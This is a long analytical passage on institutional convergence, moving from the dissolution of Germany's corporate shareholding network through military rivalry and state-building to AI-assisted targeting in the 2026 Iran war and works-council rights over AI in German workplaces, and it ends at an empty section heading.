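*Corporate Governance Reform and the German Party Paradox* (Höpner 2006) examines why the German left took this position. In the 1920s, Social Democrats and unions had welcomed links between companies as a step toward socialism. After the Second World War they came to favor competition between companies much more, probably in part because organized business had collaborated with the Nazis. Around 1980 a coalition led by Social Democrats planned to limit banks' industrial holdings by law, but fell before it could do so.

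Unions still denounced shareholder value as unadulterated capitalism. They could consistently oppose a doctrine that put shareholders first and also want managers to face more scrutiny. Worker representatives on a supervisory board may benefit from clearer accounts just as investors do. According to Höpner and Krempel, Social Democrats supported liberal reforms when these weakened the organization of business but did not change the organization of labor.

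### How much of the network is left

The table combines Höpner and Krempel's figures on shareholdings with Windolf's on shared directors.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the shareholding network, out of the 100 largest | 60 (1996) | 41 (2000) |
| Shareholding ties among the 100 largest | 168 (1996) | 80 (2000) |
| Ties through shared directors, as a share of all possible ties | 4.8% (1992) | 1.1% (2010) |
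| Seats that the average bank's executives held on non-financial companies' boards | 6.8 (1992) | 0.5 (2010) |
| The same for Deutsche Bank | 47 (1992) | 5 (2010) |

The number of shareholding ties fell by more than half in four years, before the tax exemption took effect. But mergers had removed some of these ties, and the remaining ones covered larger stakes or larger companies. The output represented by shareholdings in 2000 was still 86 percent of its 1996 level. Heinze (2004), who studied shared directors up to 2001, saw more continuity than change and doubted that Germany had developed a real market for corporate control.

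The later figures are clearer evidence of the decline. *Corporate network data* (Windolf, 2019) describes the data set behind them, which covers 614 companies in 1992 and 252 in 2010. The difference in sample size is unlikely to exaggerate the decline, since a sample with more small companies usually has a lower share of ties.

Part of the fall comes from a change in how many board seats one person could hold. A director with ten seats links 45 pairs of companies, while a director with four links only six. By 2010 Germany's corporate governance code recommended that executives of listed companies accept no more than three outside seats, and that those who exceeded this explain why. No manager in that year's sample held more than four positions in total.

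American companies had also become less connected, with the share of possible ties between them falling from 3.4 percent in the early 1990s to 1.6 percent in 2010. The German network had been denser than the American one but was now slightly thinner. On this measure, the two countries converged.

### Professing shareholder value

German companies also began to profess a commitment to shareholder value during the 1990s. Among 112 of the largest listed companies, none had done so in their annual reports in 1990, but more than 60 percent had by 2000 (Fiss and Zajac, 2004). Thyssen's 1997 report, for example, called shareholder value "our overriding goal".

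Fiss and Zajac then checked whether these companies had adopted any of three practices: a control system that judges managers by the value they create for shareholders, stock options for executives, and international accounting standards, which make it harder to hide reserves than German rules did. Some companies claimed to embrace shareholder value without putting it into practice, which Fiss and Zajac call decoupling. Managers might do this to placate investors while running the company as they think best, or to protect their own careers.

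Decoupling was less likely where powerful owners or executives were committed to shareholder value. Such owners also seem to have helped spread the doctrine. A company was more likely to profess it if it was partly owned by a bank that had already done so, but this estimate appears to be based on only about half a dozen of the 684 yearly observations. There is stronger evidence that chief executives with a degree in economics or law were more likely to adopt the language of shareholder value, especially if they were young.

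Many managers adopted the vocabulary of foreign investors while their main shareholders were still German. Banks, families and other German companies held fairly stable stakes in these firms throughout the 1990s.

The study shows that companies exaggerated in their annual reports how far management had changed, but it cannot show how workers fared, because none of the three practices concerns layoffs, pay or training. A company could adopt all three and still negotiate job cuts with its works council as before.

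### The predicted triumph of the shareholder model

In 2001, as the network was dissolving, Hansmann and Kraakman declared in *The End of History for Corporate Law* that the triumph of the shareholder-oriented company was "now assured". In this model, managers answer only to shareholders, while workers, customers and others rely on contracts and regulation outside company law.

Hansmann and Kraakman gave three reasons for expecting convergence: the failure of the alternatives, competition, and the growing number of people who own shares, including through pension funds. They thought shareholder-oriented companies could raise capital more cheaply and would abandon bad investments sooner. But they did not expect these companies to drive out all others. A company whose owners accept low returns can undercut a more efficient rival and even take its customers. They therefore expected the shareholder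 model to win mainly among start-ups and in new industries, while older companies in mature markets kept other models.

Their evidence on performance was thin. They pointed to the recent strength of the American economy compared with Germany, Japan and France, but acknowledged that only fifteen years earlier many people had thought German and Japanese companies were winning. They answered that American companies had not yet been run for shareholders then. This is possible, but it leaves only about a decade of evidence for the model's superiority.

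Hansmann and Kraakman were largely right about German finance. They noted that the plan to abolish the tax on share sales would probably break up large shareholdings, and they expected companies to change their practices before parliaments changed the law.

Hansmann and Kraakman's predictions about codetermination were less accurate. They argued that employees' interests differ too much for them to govern a company well, especially together with investors, and that codetermination would not spread. Ten years later, in *Reflections on the End of History for Corporate Law* (2011), they wrote that it was "clearly on its way out", mainly because growing companies could avoid it by becoming European Companies.

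Many companies used this and other ways around the law. Yet the number of companies with equal worker representation on their boards fell by only 14 percent between 2002 and 2022, while ties between companies through shared directors fell by about three-quarters between 1992 and 2010. France has since introduced worker directors too, though only one or two per company.

Hansmann and Kraakman emphasize that their original article gave no date for convergence in practice, so slow change does not refute it. They also suggest that German companies may escape much of the cost of codetermination by winning over the labor directors. If so, competition puts little pressure on the codetermination law, and the law is less likely to disappear. They concede that their argument is weakest for societies that would give up some prosperity for stability, though they think such societies would do better to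 regulate markets than to change who controls companies.

### Weak dependence or slow adjustment

If the theory of complementarity is right, an economy that combines liberal finance with coordinated labor relations should come under pressure to liberalize its labor relations too. Large German companies have been close to this combination since at least 2010, and their labor institutions have not collapsed.

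One explanation is that these institutions never depended heavily on the network. German industry financed much of its investment from its own profits, and banks were not the only patient owners. Among the companies that Fiss and Zajac studied, families and other German companies held more shares than domestic banks did. Most medium-sized companies hardly used the stock market.

Public money could also partly replace patient investors. In 2009 German output fell by more than 5 percent, but unemployment barely rose, partly because the state subsidized the pay of employees on shorter hours. Companies could keep skilled workers through the recession even though banks had by then given up most of their industrial board seats. This suggests that job security needs some form of patient funding, but not necessarily from banks.

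The other explanation is that labor relations are still adjusting. Employers cannot quickly undo long-standing job guarantees, and works councils have legal rights whoever owns the company. Managers under pressure from shareholders might instead cut costs gradually, by outsourcing services or demanding exceptions from industry agreements, and German companies did both.

The timing and location of the decline fit this second explanation poorly. Company pacts and outsourcing were already spreading in the 1990s, while the network was still largely intact, and the opening of Eastern Europe gave employers a separate reason to demand concessions. Collective agreements and works councils are also weakest in small workplaces, most of which were outside the network, and survive best in large companies, where finance changed most. A lag remains possible, but weak dependence explains more of what has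 happened so far.

Comparing companies would be more informative than these national trends. If patient owners matter, companies that lost a bank as a major shareholder should have cut more jobs in later recessions and trained fewer apprentices than similar companies that still had a family or another long-term owner.

The politics of the reform also fit poorly with Hall and Soskice's expectation that employers and workers would defend institutions that supported one another. The leading banks wanted to sell their industrial shares, and a party allied with the unions removed the tax that had discouraged such sales. The banks and the party may have underestimated what the network did for German workers, but they did not act as if secure jobs depended on it.

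## Military rivalry as a force for similar institutions

Germany could take decades to dissolve its company network because a trading country usually loses only some income by keeping an outdated institution. A state that falls behind a military rival, however, may not survive. Poland, for example, ceased to exist as a state in 1795, after Prussia, Russia and Austria had divided it among themselves in three steps.

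Selection pressure is the degree to which rivalry eliminates states that do not adopt the more competitive institutions, shrinks them or forces them to change. It should be stronger in war than in trade, where changes in wages and exchange rates can offset much of the disadvantage of an inefficient rule. If competition makes national institutions alike anywhere, it should therefore do so among states that fight one another.

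### How war could make states alike

The simplest mechanism is conquest, in which stronger states eliminate weaker ones along with their institutions. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had some 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Rulers of the surviving states study the army that won the last war and copy it. They also need tax collectors, accounts and courts to pay and feed their soldiers, and may end up with a modern bureaucracy that nobody planned.

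Scholars disagree about which mechanism matters most in making rival states' institutions similar. In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states have no higher authority to protect them, so those that ignore their rivals' successful methods suffer. But he also observed that states cease to exist far less often than firms do, so much of the similarity would have to come from imitation rather than the elimination of weaker states.

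João Resende-Santos developed this part of the theory in a 2007 book on Argentina, Brazil and Chile. Many governments had admired the French army until Prussia and its allies defeated France in 1870–71. Chile hired a German officer in 1885 to rebuild its military training, and Argentina, which feared Chile, later brought in German instructors too. Resende-Santos argues that countries copy the army that has most recently proved itself, and copy more of it when they feel more threatened.

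Tilly (1990) gives more weight to the fiscal demands of war. Russian tsars, short of cash, forced nobles and peasants into service, while the Dutch could borrow from merchants. In Tilly's account, both routes eventually led toward the same kind of national state, because war came to require large standing armies that few other political units could afford.

Hendrik Spruyt thinks war alone cannot explain why territorial states displaced rivals such as city-states and leagues of trading towns. In *Institutional selection in international relations* (1994), he points out that these states also standardized weights and measures and made their economies more efficient, which increased their capacity to wage war. States also preferred to deal with rulers who could make commitments for everyone within fixed borders. In *War, Trade, and State Formation*, he describes how the European model spread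 to other continents much faster than it had developed in Europe, and under strong external pressure. A country may therefore have the same outward form as its neighbors because an empire imposed it.

The theories of Waltz, Tilly and Spruyt mainly concern armies, tax systems and borders. All three could be right even if no two states had the same parliament or labor law.

### When money began to win wars

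Medieval rulers fought constantly too, but most of them never built strong states. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, argue that this was because money did little to decide who won wars at the time. Once cannon could destroy medieval walls within hours, rulers needed expensive new fortresses. They also began to keep trained soldiers in peacetime. The military regularly accounted for 80 percent or more of government spending.

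In their model, two rulers decide how much to invest in a central tax system, which local nobles resist. If they go to war, the winner takes both rulers' revenue. If their populations are equal, a ruler with revenue *R* defeats one with revenue *S* with probability *R*^λ/(*R*^λ + *S*^λ), where λ measures how much money matters in war. Suppose one ruler collects 10 units of revenue, the other collects 2, and war is certain. The table shows how much each can expect to gain by collecting one more unit while the other's revenue stays the same.

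| Importance of money | Richer ruler's chance of victory | Richer ruler's expected gain | Poorer ruler's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| λ = 1 | 83% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| λ = 3 | 99% | 1.02 | 0.25 |

In peacetime each ruler would keep the whole extra unit of revenue. When money does not affect the outcome of war, the expected gain is only half a unit, because the enemy may win and take it. Frequent war then discourages state-building. When money is decisive, the richer ruler has a strong incentive to collect more, but the poorer one can expect to keep only a quarter of the extra revenue, which may not be worth a fight with the nobility.

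Gennaioli and Voth expect internally divided states to stop competing while cohesive ones build up their tax systems. War can therefore make states less alike for a long time, until the stronger ones absorb the weaker or all the remaining powers build up their tax systems too.

To test the theory, they collected data on 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650 the richer power won fewer than half, and a larger revenue advantage did not help. After 1650 richer powers won more consistently. Over the whole period, an increase of one standard deviation in the revenue gap raised the richer side's chance of winning from 54.5 to 62.8 percent. The change around 1650 is less certain than this overall relationship, because the regression for the earlier period uses only 38 battles and the difference between the two periods' estimates is well within the margin of error.

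The growth of taxation also fits the theory. Gennaioli and Voth measure revenue per person in days of an urban worker's wage. In England it rose from 1.5 days in 1500 to 15.5 in the 1780s, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. As money became more important for victory, revenue rose about two and a half times as steeply in cohesive states as in divided ones. After 1650, revenue by this measure had a 33 percent chance of falling from one half-century to the next in divided states, compared with 12.5 percent in cohesive ones. These results come from only 53 observations, and Gennaioli and Voth present them as correlations consistent with their theory, not as proof of cause.

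Poland is the extreme case. Its revenue was half of England's in 1500 but only 5 percent of it in 1780. Tax reforms failed because the assembly of nobles had to approve them unanimously.

### Four attempts at defensive modernization

Defensive modernization is the reform of a state's army, taxes, schools or law by rulers who fear defeat by a stronger rival. Prussia, the Ottoman Empire, Japan and China attempted it in the nineteenth century.

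Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in October 1806 and then stripped the kingdom of about half its territory. Prussian reformers wanted soldiers as committed as those of revolutionary France, so they opened the officer corps to commoners and eventually made military service universal. They also ended serfdom and gave towns self-government. But the king still ruled without a national parliament until 1848, and nobles kept much of their power in the countryside. Peasants often had to surrender a third or more of their land to own the rest outright. Prussia helped defeat Napoleon in 1813–15 and unified Germany under its own leadership in 1871.

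**The Ottoman Empire.** Sultan Selim III founded a European-style corps in the 1790s, but the Janissaries, an old infantry force with privileges to defend, helped overthrow him in 1807. Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries in 1826 and built a new army. From 1839 the government added ministries, state schools and law codes partly based on French ones, and promised equality to subjects of all religions. The sultans kept their throne, and religious courts kept their authority over family matters. The government tried to abolish tax farming, in which private contractors collect taxes for profit, but soon brought it back. It borrowed heavily abroad and defaulted in the 1870s. The empire lost most of its European territory but lasted until 1922.

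In 1853 American warships demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan then had about 260 domains with their own armies and taxes, and the shogun, the most powerful lord, directly ruled only about 15 percent of the country. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) describes how four domains overthrew the shogun in 1868 in the emperor's name. The victors had campaigned against foreigners but copied them once in power. Within a few years they replaced the domains with prefectures, turned the samurai's stipends into government bonds, and introduced conscription, a national land tax and compulsory schooling. They kept the emperor and built on the domains' local administration.

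Many Japanese resisted. Some peasants believed that the new telegraph lines carried their blood to foreigners. The government crushed the revolts but also made concessions, cutting the land tax from 3 to 2.5 percent of land value in 1877 and compulsory schooling from eight years to three in 1880. Japan defeated China in 1894–95.

After China's Qing dynasty lost two wars to European powers, its officials built arsenals, shipyards, naval academies and foreign-language schools from the 1860s. They left landownership, local government and the examinations for recruiting officials largely unchanged. In 1877, amid local unrest, officials dismantled the country's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometer line. The leadership seriously considered broader change only after the defeat by Japan, and in the early 1900s the court announced reforms modeled on Japan's. The reforms included provincial assemblies,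 which took advantage of an army mutiny in 1911 to declare independence from the dynasty, and the dynasty fell the following year.

Other rulers, including some in Egypt and Iran, also tried to catch up with Europe. Pseudoerasmus (2014) argues in the economic history blog post *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence* that only Japan both transformed its institutions and achieved sustained growth.

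### Why Japan centralized and China did not

In his 1990 history of countries that imported the European army, David Ralston emphasizes that such an army depended on schools, taxes and capable officials as well as weapons. On the usual view, Japan's leaders accepted these wider changes, while China's hoped to buy modern arms and keep the old order. Koyama and colleagues argue that the two leaderships' attitudes differed so much because both countries had come under threat from more than one side and China was much larger.

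A simplified version of their model shows why size matters. Suppose a country is a straight line with an enemy at each end and needs 4 units of military capacity at each frontier. Capacity falls by 1 for every unit of distance from a base. A base costs 10 plus the square of its capacity.

| Length of the country | Cost of one central base | Cost of a base at each frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 + 5² = 35 | 2 × (10 + 4²) = 52 |
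| 8 | 10 + 8² = 74 | 2 × (10 + 4²) = 52 |

The small country does better with one center and the large one with two, which also affects how easily each can carry out reforms. In the small country, the central base provides at least 4 units of capacity everywhere, so the government can also enforce a new land tax or school law. In the large country, capacity drops to zero in the middle, and reformers would first have to build a state there.

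For most of its history, China's main threat came from the northern steppe, and its officials were concentrated in the north. Western navies then threatened the southern coast while Russia advanced by land. During the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, the court let provinces raise their own armies and taxes, and the provinces kept much of this independence afterwards. Japan centralized under similar foreign pressure. In 1876 its government ordered prefectures to send their surplus revenue to the finance ministry.

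The explanation is plausible but hard to test on so few countries. Korea and Vietnam were smaller than Japan and lost their independence, so under the theory only states of middling size had an advantage, and it is easy to decide which size was right once the outcome is known. Japan had other advantages. Its old and new rulers shared a background as samurai administrators, and it could borrow institutions that had developed in European countries of similar size. By comparison, a single Chinese province, Jiangsu, had 44 million people in 1850, almost twice as many as the United States.

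Other research suggests that rivalry need not produce the same structure everywhere. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* concludes that international competition creates centralized states in high-density systems but decentralized empires in low-density ones. It also questions Tilly's fiscal mechanism, because leaders with domestic rivals try to maximize revenue whether or not they face a foreign threat.

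### Rivalry, schools and technology

Conscripts who can read instructions are more useful to an army, and schools can teach loyalty to the nation. After its defeat by Prussia, France made primary education free and compulsory in 1881–82. *Education and military rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019) examines data on European countries over the previous 150 years and a larger group of countries since the Second World War, and finds that governments invested more in education when they faced military threats.

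They also found that democratic institutions were negatively correlated with investment in education. Military threat is therefore a useful alternative to the explanation that governments built schools mainly because voters demanded them. But these findings are associations and may not be causal. For example, a nationalist government might both provoke its neighbors and build schools to teach patriotism.

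Military rivalry also seems to spread technology. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. It argues that leaders then worry more about attack or coercion, and so support policies that speed up adoption. Rivalry can therefore spread schools and technology among countries whose governments remain very different.

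### Whether armies learn from war

In a 2019 book, the political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts that states learn from war, or that war eliminates the ineffective ones, as reliably as these theories require. To learn from a defeat, a government must know whether better guns, better generals, stronger allies or luck decided it, and it seldom has enough comparable wars to tell. Elimination produces more effective states only if ineffective ones disappear often and the conditions for success stay stable long enough for better states to replace them.

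Sharman also challenges the view that superior armies explain early European expansion. Before the nineteenth century, Europeans in Asia and Africa usually relied on small forces, local allies and the tolerance of powerful rulers. They rarely used the large, drilled armies that had supposedly given Europe its advantage.

The battle data partly support Sharman. If richer states did not win more often before 1650, a ruler could not easily have learned from the results of battles that a better tax system was worth having. The lesson was probably clearer later, but even then governments sometimes copied things that had little to do with winning. When Chile's army adopted German training, it also adopted Prussian-style uniforms and the goose step, presumably for prestige.

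Strong military powers have also had very different political systems. In 1914 France was a republic, Russia an autocracy and Germany a monarchy whose chancellor did not answer to parliament, although all three had conscript armies and general staffs. The United States and the Soviet Union spent four decades after the Second World War preparing to fight each other, one with a market economy and the other with a planned economy.

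Military rivalry did not prevent strong labor rights either. West Germany, on the front line of the Cold War, gave coal and steel workers half the seats on supervisory boards in 1951, four years before it began to rebuild its army. American protection may have made this easier. The makeup of a steel company's board probably also has too little effect on military strength for rivalry to select against worker representation.

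The evidence for convergence is strongest for institutions that directly supply an army with money, equipment and trained people, and much weaker for other political and economic institutions.

### Competition as a limit on political choice

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a way to reconcile such variety with strong competitive pressure. Scholars of technology have long disagreed about whether societies shape technology or the reverse, and Dafoe argued that both can be true at different scales. People may have real influence over a particular technology in a particular place, but over long periods military and economic competition restricts the paths that whole societies can follow. For example, Chinese officials could dismantle one railway in 1877, but a great power that never adopted railways would have risked defeat.

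On this account, rulers adopt a technology because they fear what will happen if only their rivals have it, even if they neither want it nor believe that it will improve their subjects' lives. They should have more choice when rivalry eases or when several ways of organizing a society work about equally well.

*Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024) examines how competitive pressure and technology affect the internal structure of states. If technology affects which structures are competitive, a structure that succeeds in one period may not succeed in the next. Mass armies gave governments a reason to educate their people, and weapons that need few soldiers could weaken that reason.

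In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue that the deepest military changes come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, rather than from particular weapons. They extend the argument to AI. A government cannot get the full benefit of a general-purpose technology by buying a few weapons, so competitive pressure may reach far beyond its army.

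### The Maven system in the Iran war

The United States used AI extensively in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Its Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, combines intelligence and helps commanders select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

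One strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, while IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) puts the number of children at 123. By late November the Pentagon had not published its investigation, which reportedly attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven.

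How much the software contributed is still disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target, but also reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, traces the basic error to a military record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

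If Petraeus is right, Maven's role was formally only advisory. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target, which makes meaningful human control harder. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thought that checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

The military advantage is uncertain too. In March the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI tools helped leaders make decisions faster than the enemy could react. By July he had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. Other governments may copy the system anyway, because its speed is much easier to observe than its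 effect on the outcome of the war.

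## AI at work where employees have strong rights

Companies usually face less pressure than armies to delegate decisions to AI, and in some countries employees have a say in whether they do. In a German workplace with a works council, for example, the employer needs the council's consent to install software that can monitor staff. Rights like this could slow the adoption of AI, change how companies use it, or make little difference.

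### Who uses AI at work

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of workers in the United States and six European countries, conducted in January and February 2026. In the United States, 43 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with a European average of 32 percent. Britain had the highest rate of the six European countries, at 36.3 percent, and Italy the lowest, at 25.6 percent. Sweden and the Netherlands ranked above Germany and France.

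Britain is the only liberal market economy among the six, so its lead fits the idea that strong labor institutions slow AI. The other rankings fit less well. Collective agreements cover far more employees in Sweden than in Germany, yet Swedes use AI more. Britain also looks less like the United States when measured by time spent using AI. American workers spent 5.2 percent of their working time using it, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. The share was roughly half as large in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, and less than a third as large in Germany, France and Italy.

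Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey of firms with at least ten employees. The table shows the share of these firms that used at least one of eight kinds of AI in early 2025, as reported by Bick and colleagues.

| Country | Type of economy | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Finland, Sweden | Coordinated | More than 35% in each |
| Netherlands | Coordinated | About 34% |
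| United States (projected) | Liberal | 34% |
| Germany | Coordinated | 26% |
| Ireland | Liberal | 20% |
| EU average | | 20% |

The three Nordic countries had the highest rates of AI use in the survey, so strong unions and wide bargaining coverage have not kept them from leading Europe. Their wealth may be part of the reason, since firms in richer countries generally use more AI.

The American figure of 34 percent is the least certain. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms only whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In early 2025, 7 percent said they did, a higher share than in any European country with data except Sweden and Austria. Bick and colleagues projected the 34 percent from the relation between the two measures in Europe. When the Census Bureau broadened its question, only 17 percent of American firms reported using AI.

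Estimates of AI use in Germany vary just as much. *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom, reports that 36 percent of German companies used AI in 2025, up from 20 percent a year earlier. A survey of senior executives put the share at 65 percent.

These figures are also a poor measure of how much work people and firms delegate to AI. A worker who asks a chatbot to improve an email counts as a user, and so does a firm whose only AI system turns speech into text.

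### Management and dismissal rules

The gap between the United States and Europe is partly due to Americans working more often in large firms and in industries and occupations that use AI heavily. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, these differences account for about 55 percent of the gap on average, or roughly 6 of the 11 percentage points. They account for all of it in Sweden but leave a large part unexplained in Germany, France and Italy.

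Management also seems to matter. The researchers asked workers whether their employer rewards good performance, promotes on merit and deals with poor performance, and combined the answers into an index. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a 9.6-percentage-point increase in the share of workers using AI. Better-managed firms were more likely to encourage staff to use AI and to give them the tools. Differences in workforce, industry and employer encouragement together accounted for more than 95 percent of the gap in five of the six countries.

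Labor institutions could still be part of the explanation. Job protection and negotiated pay scales may make it harder to dismiss poor performers or reward good ones, so the index may partly measure labor law. An employer who has to negotiate with a works council may also delay encouraging staff to use AI. Encouragement can also result from adoption, because a firm that has already paid for AI tools wants its staff to use them.

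Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested the effect of job protection more directly, using Eurostat data on 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. They reasoned that strict rules on hiring and firing should matter most in industries with high staff turnover. Suppose 10 percent of hotels and 30 percent of chemical companies use AI in a country with strict rules, compared with 18 and 32 percent in a country with looser ones. The gap between the industries is 20 points in the first country and 14 in the second, and the researchers would attribute the extra 6 points to the rules.

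They found that strict dismissal rules went with lower AI adoption in high-turnover industries. They attribute this to the rules making it harder and more expensive to reorganize the workforce around a new technology. They also note that job protection can encourage employers to train their staff, which would help adoption. They compared industries within each country, so their results cannot show whether countries with strict rules use less AI overall. Denmark's high adoption rate and loose dismissal rules are consistent with their finding. Finland fits less well, because its firms were already among the leaders in adoption before the government's looser dismissal rules took effect in 2026.

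The loss from slower adoption appears modest so far. Bick and colleagues calculated from workers' own estimates that AI saved 2.3 percent of all working time in the United States and between 1.0 and 1.8 percent in the European countries. Changes in wages or exchange rates could offset a difference of about one percent. But the gap in adoption is growing. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States and by no more than 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy.

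More may also be at stake than the time saved. European industries with AI adoption 10 percentage points higher had 2 to 5 percentage points more productivity growth over the periods studied, which ended in 2024. Bick and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the additional growth, and industries already improving quickly may have adopted AI sooner.

### What a works council can demand

German works councils have no general right to approve or reject AI. Their strongest power over it comes from an older rule that monitoring equipment needs their consent. According to Grasy, Seibold and Klengel (2024), in *KI und algorithmische Systeme verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen*, the Federal Labor Court has extended this rule to any software that makes monitoring possible, even if the employer does not intend to monitor anyone, and to the whole product, even if only one function could record what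 employees do. A customer-service assistant that stores which employee sent each reply would therefore need the works council's consent.

An employer who goes ahead without the council's agreement or a decision by the conciliation committee risks a court order to stop. A council can also insist on a say when a system endangers employees' physical or mental health.

A 2021 German law explicitly extended works councils' rights to cover AI. A council that has to assess an AI system no longer has to prove that it needs an outside expert, because the law now treats one as necessary. The employer must consult the council about plans to use AI in organizing work. The council's existing right to approve guidelines for selecting staff also applies when AI draws up the guidelines.

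The council also has power over the warehouse rota because daily working hours need its consent, whether or not the software monitors anyone. The employer cannot let an AI system set the hours until the council has agreed to either the rota itself or the rules the system will follow.

The council has much less influence over an AI system that sets prices or chooses investments. It can object to the way the system records employees' work, but it cannot require that a person make the business decision or veto job cuts that follow from automation. A Hamburg labor court ruled in January 2024 that a council could not stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer had no access to the data.

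Other limits are practical. Most private-sector employees in Germany have no works council. Grasy and colleagues write that employers often ignore the duty to inform and consult because the penalties are too weak. Companies also tend to choose software for the whole group, sometimes at a foreign head office where German information rights do not apply. According to the OECD, German unions and employers often lack the AI expertise needed for such consultation.

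### The agreement at IBM

In 2019, IBM's German holding company, which has about 7,000 employees, wanted to introduce an AI system that would advise managers on employees' pay raises. The group works council, which represents employees in several of the group's companies, expected many more such systems and negotiated a framework agreement to cover them all. Grasy and colleagues describe the agreement in a study for the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, for which they interviewed works council members, their advisers and union officials, but no managers.

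The agreement does not define AI, because a definition could soon become outdated or exclude systems that affect employees. Management and the council decide together whether a system counts as AI. If they disagree, the council's view prevails, according to its chair, Frank Remers. The employer then answers a list of questions, and the council uses the answers to place the system in one of five risk categories.

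| Risk | Example or criterion | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | No monitoring of behavior or performance | Review and entry in a public list on the company's intranet |
| Low | Only the employee and the manager see the information | The same |
| Medium or high | Greater risks to employees | A written protocol or a fuller agreement with detailed rules |
| Very high | The system itself decides on personnel matters such as a transfer | Prohibition |

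Management long resisted the last category because it amounted to a ban. Under the agreement, AI may prepare decisions and make suggestions, but a person must make the final decision.

Further clauses are meant to give that person a real choice. The company has to check the quality of the data and the algorithm. Remers explained that this matters when a system judges people because the data employees leave in internal systems may be wrong or incomplete. The company must also tell employees how riskier systems work, in language they can understand. Employees can challenge a suggestion with their manager, the personnel department or the works council, and have a right to get it corrected when it is obviously wrong.

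Difficult cases can go to an AI ethics council made up of AI specialists and senior representatives of the personnel department, the works council and disabled employees. It advises on new systems, mediates conflicts and monitors whether the company follows the principles. The union would like the council to include someone from outside IBM. An older agreement on software provides for a conciliation committee if negotiations over a system fail, and names its chair.

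When Grasy and colleagues studied the agreement in 2022, IBM had introduced only low-risk systems in Germany. The ethics council had debated principles but had not yet dealt with a specific system. The study therefore shows what a works council could get an employer to sign, but not whether the stricter clauses work. IBM was an unusually willing employer, because it sells AI and wanted to show German customers that they could introduce it with their works councils' consent.

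A rule that a person must make the final decision can also become a formality. A manager with forty pay reviews to finish in a day may accept every suggestion from an AI system. Grasy and colleagues acknowledge that heavy workloads leave little time to question a system. The rule protects employees only if managers have the time and knowledge to disagree.

The works council at the German subsidiary of DuPont, an American chemical company, went further. DuPont wanted to introduce Workday, a personnel management program, quickly and worldwide. The council brought in outside experts and used the time pressure to win a ban on AI in the program, something management had previously called impossible. DuPont still got its new software, and the council receives quarterly reports on the analyses the company runs with it.

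At Heidelberg Materials, a cement company, AI helps employees run kilns by warning them of blockages early. Many workers find the system helpful because the plants can keep up production even when shifts are short-staffed. Safety concerns have kept people in charge of the kilns for now. But the works council expects automation to eliminate some jobs in the long run, and doubts that retraining can keep everyone at the company.

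### Assisting and delegating systems

*Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus*, published by the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's institute I.M.U., presents PROTIS-BIT, a project that helps works councils assess algorithmic systems. A council first checks whether a system is new, because employers often use the term AI for ordinary software that they are introducing late. It then asks whether people still make the decisions with the system's help or delegate them to it. Schröter, who wrote the report, thinks councils should consider how a system will change work as well as what it can do today.

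A rota system that makes suggestions is an assisting system, while one that issues the rota is a delegating system. But delegating systems include both those whose decisions an employee representative can overturn and those that nobody can practically reverse. To tell these apart, a council would also have to ask who can change a decision, how quickly, and whether the company could still do the work without the system.

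The project offers tools for negotiating such details before the employer buys the software. These include checklists, a plan for the council's involvement and a moderated discussion of what the system should do. The project tested its approach in offices and factories. Early involvement matters because a council has less influence once the employer has chosen and trained a system.

In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guide for IG Metall, Grasy suggests aims that a council might propose for the preamble to an agreement. These include keeping the company competitive and ensuring that machines' decisions do not bind employees. Grasy also suggests stating there that job cuts and lower pay are not goals of using AI. A preamble mainly helps courts interpret the rest of an agreement, so employees would need the separate clauses on jobs and pay that the guide also recommends.

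### Whether representation slows new technology

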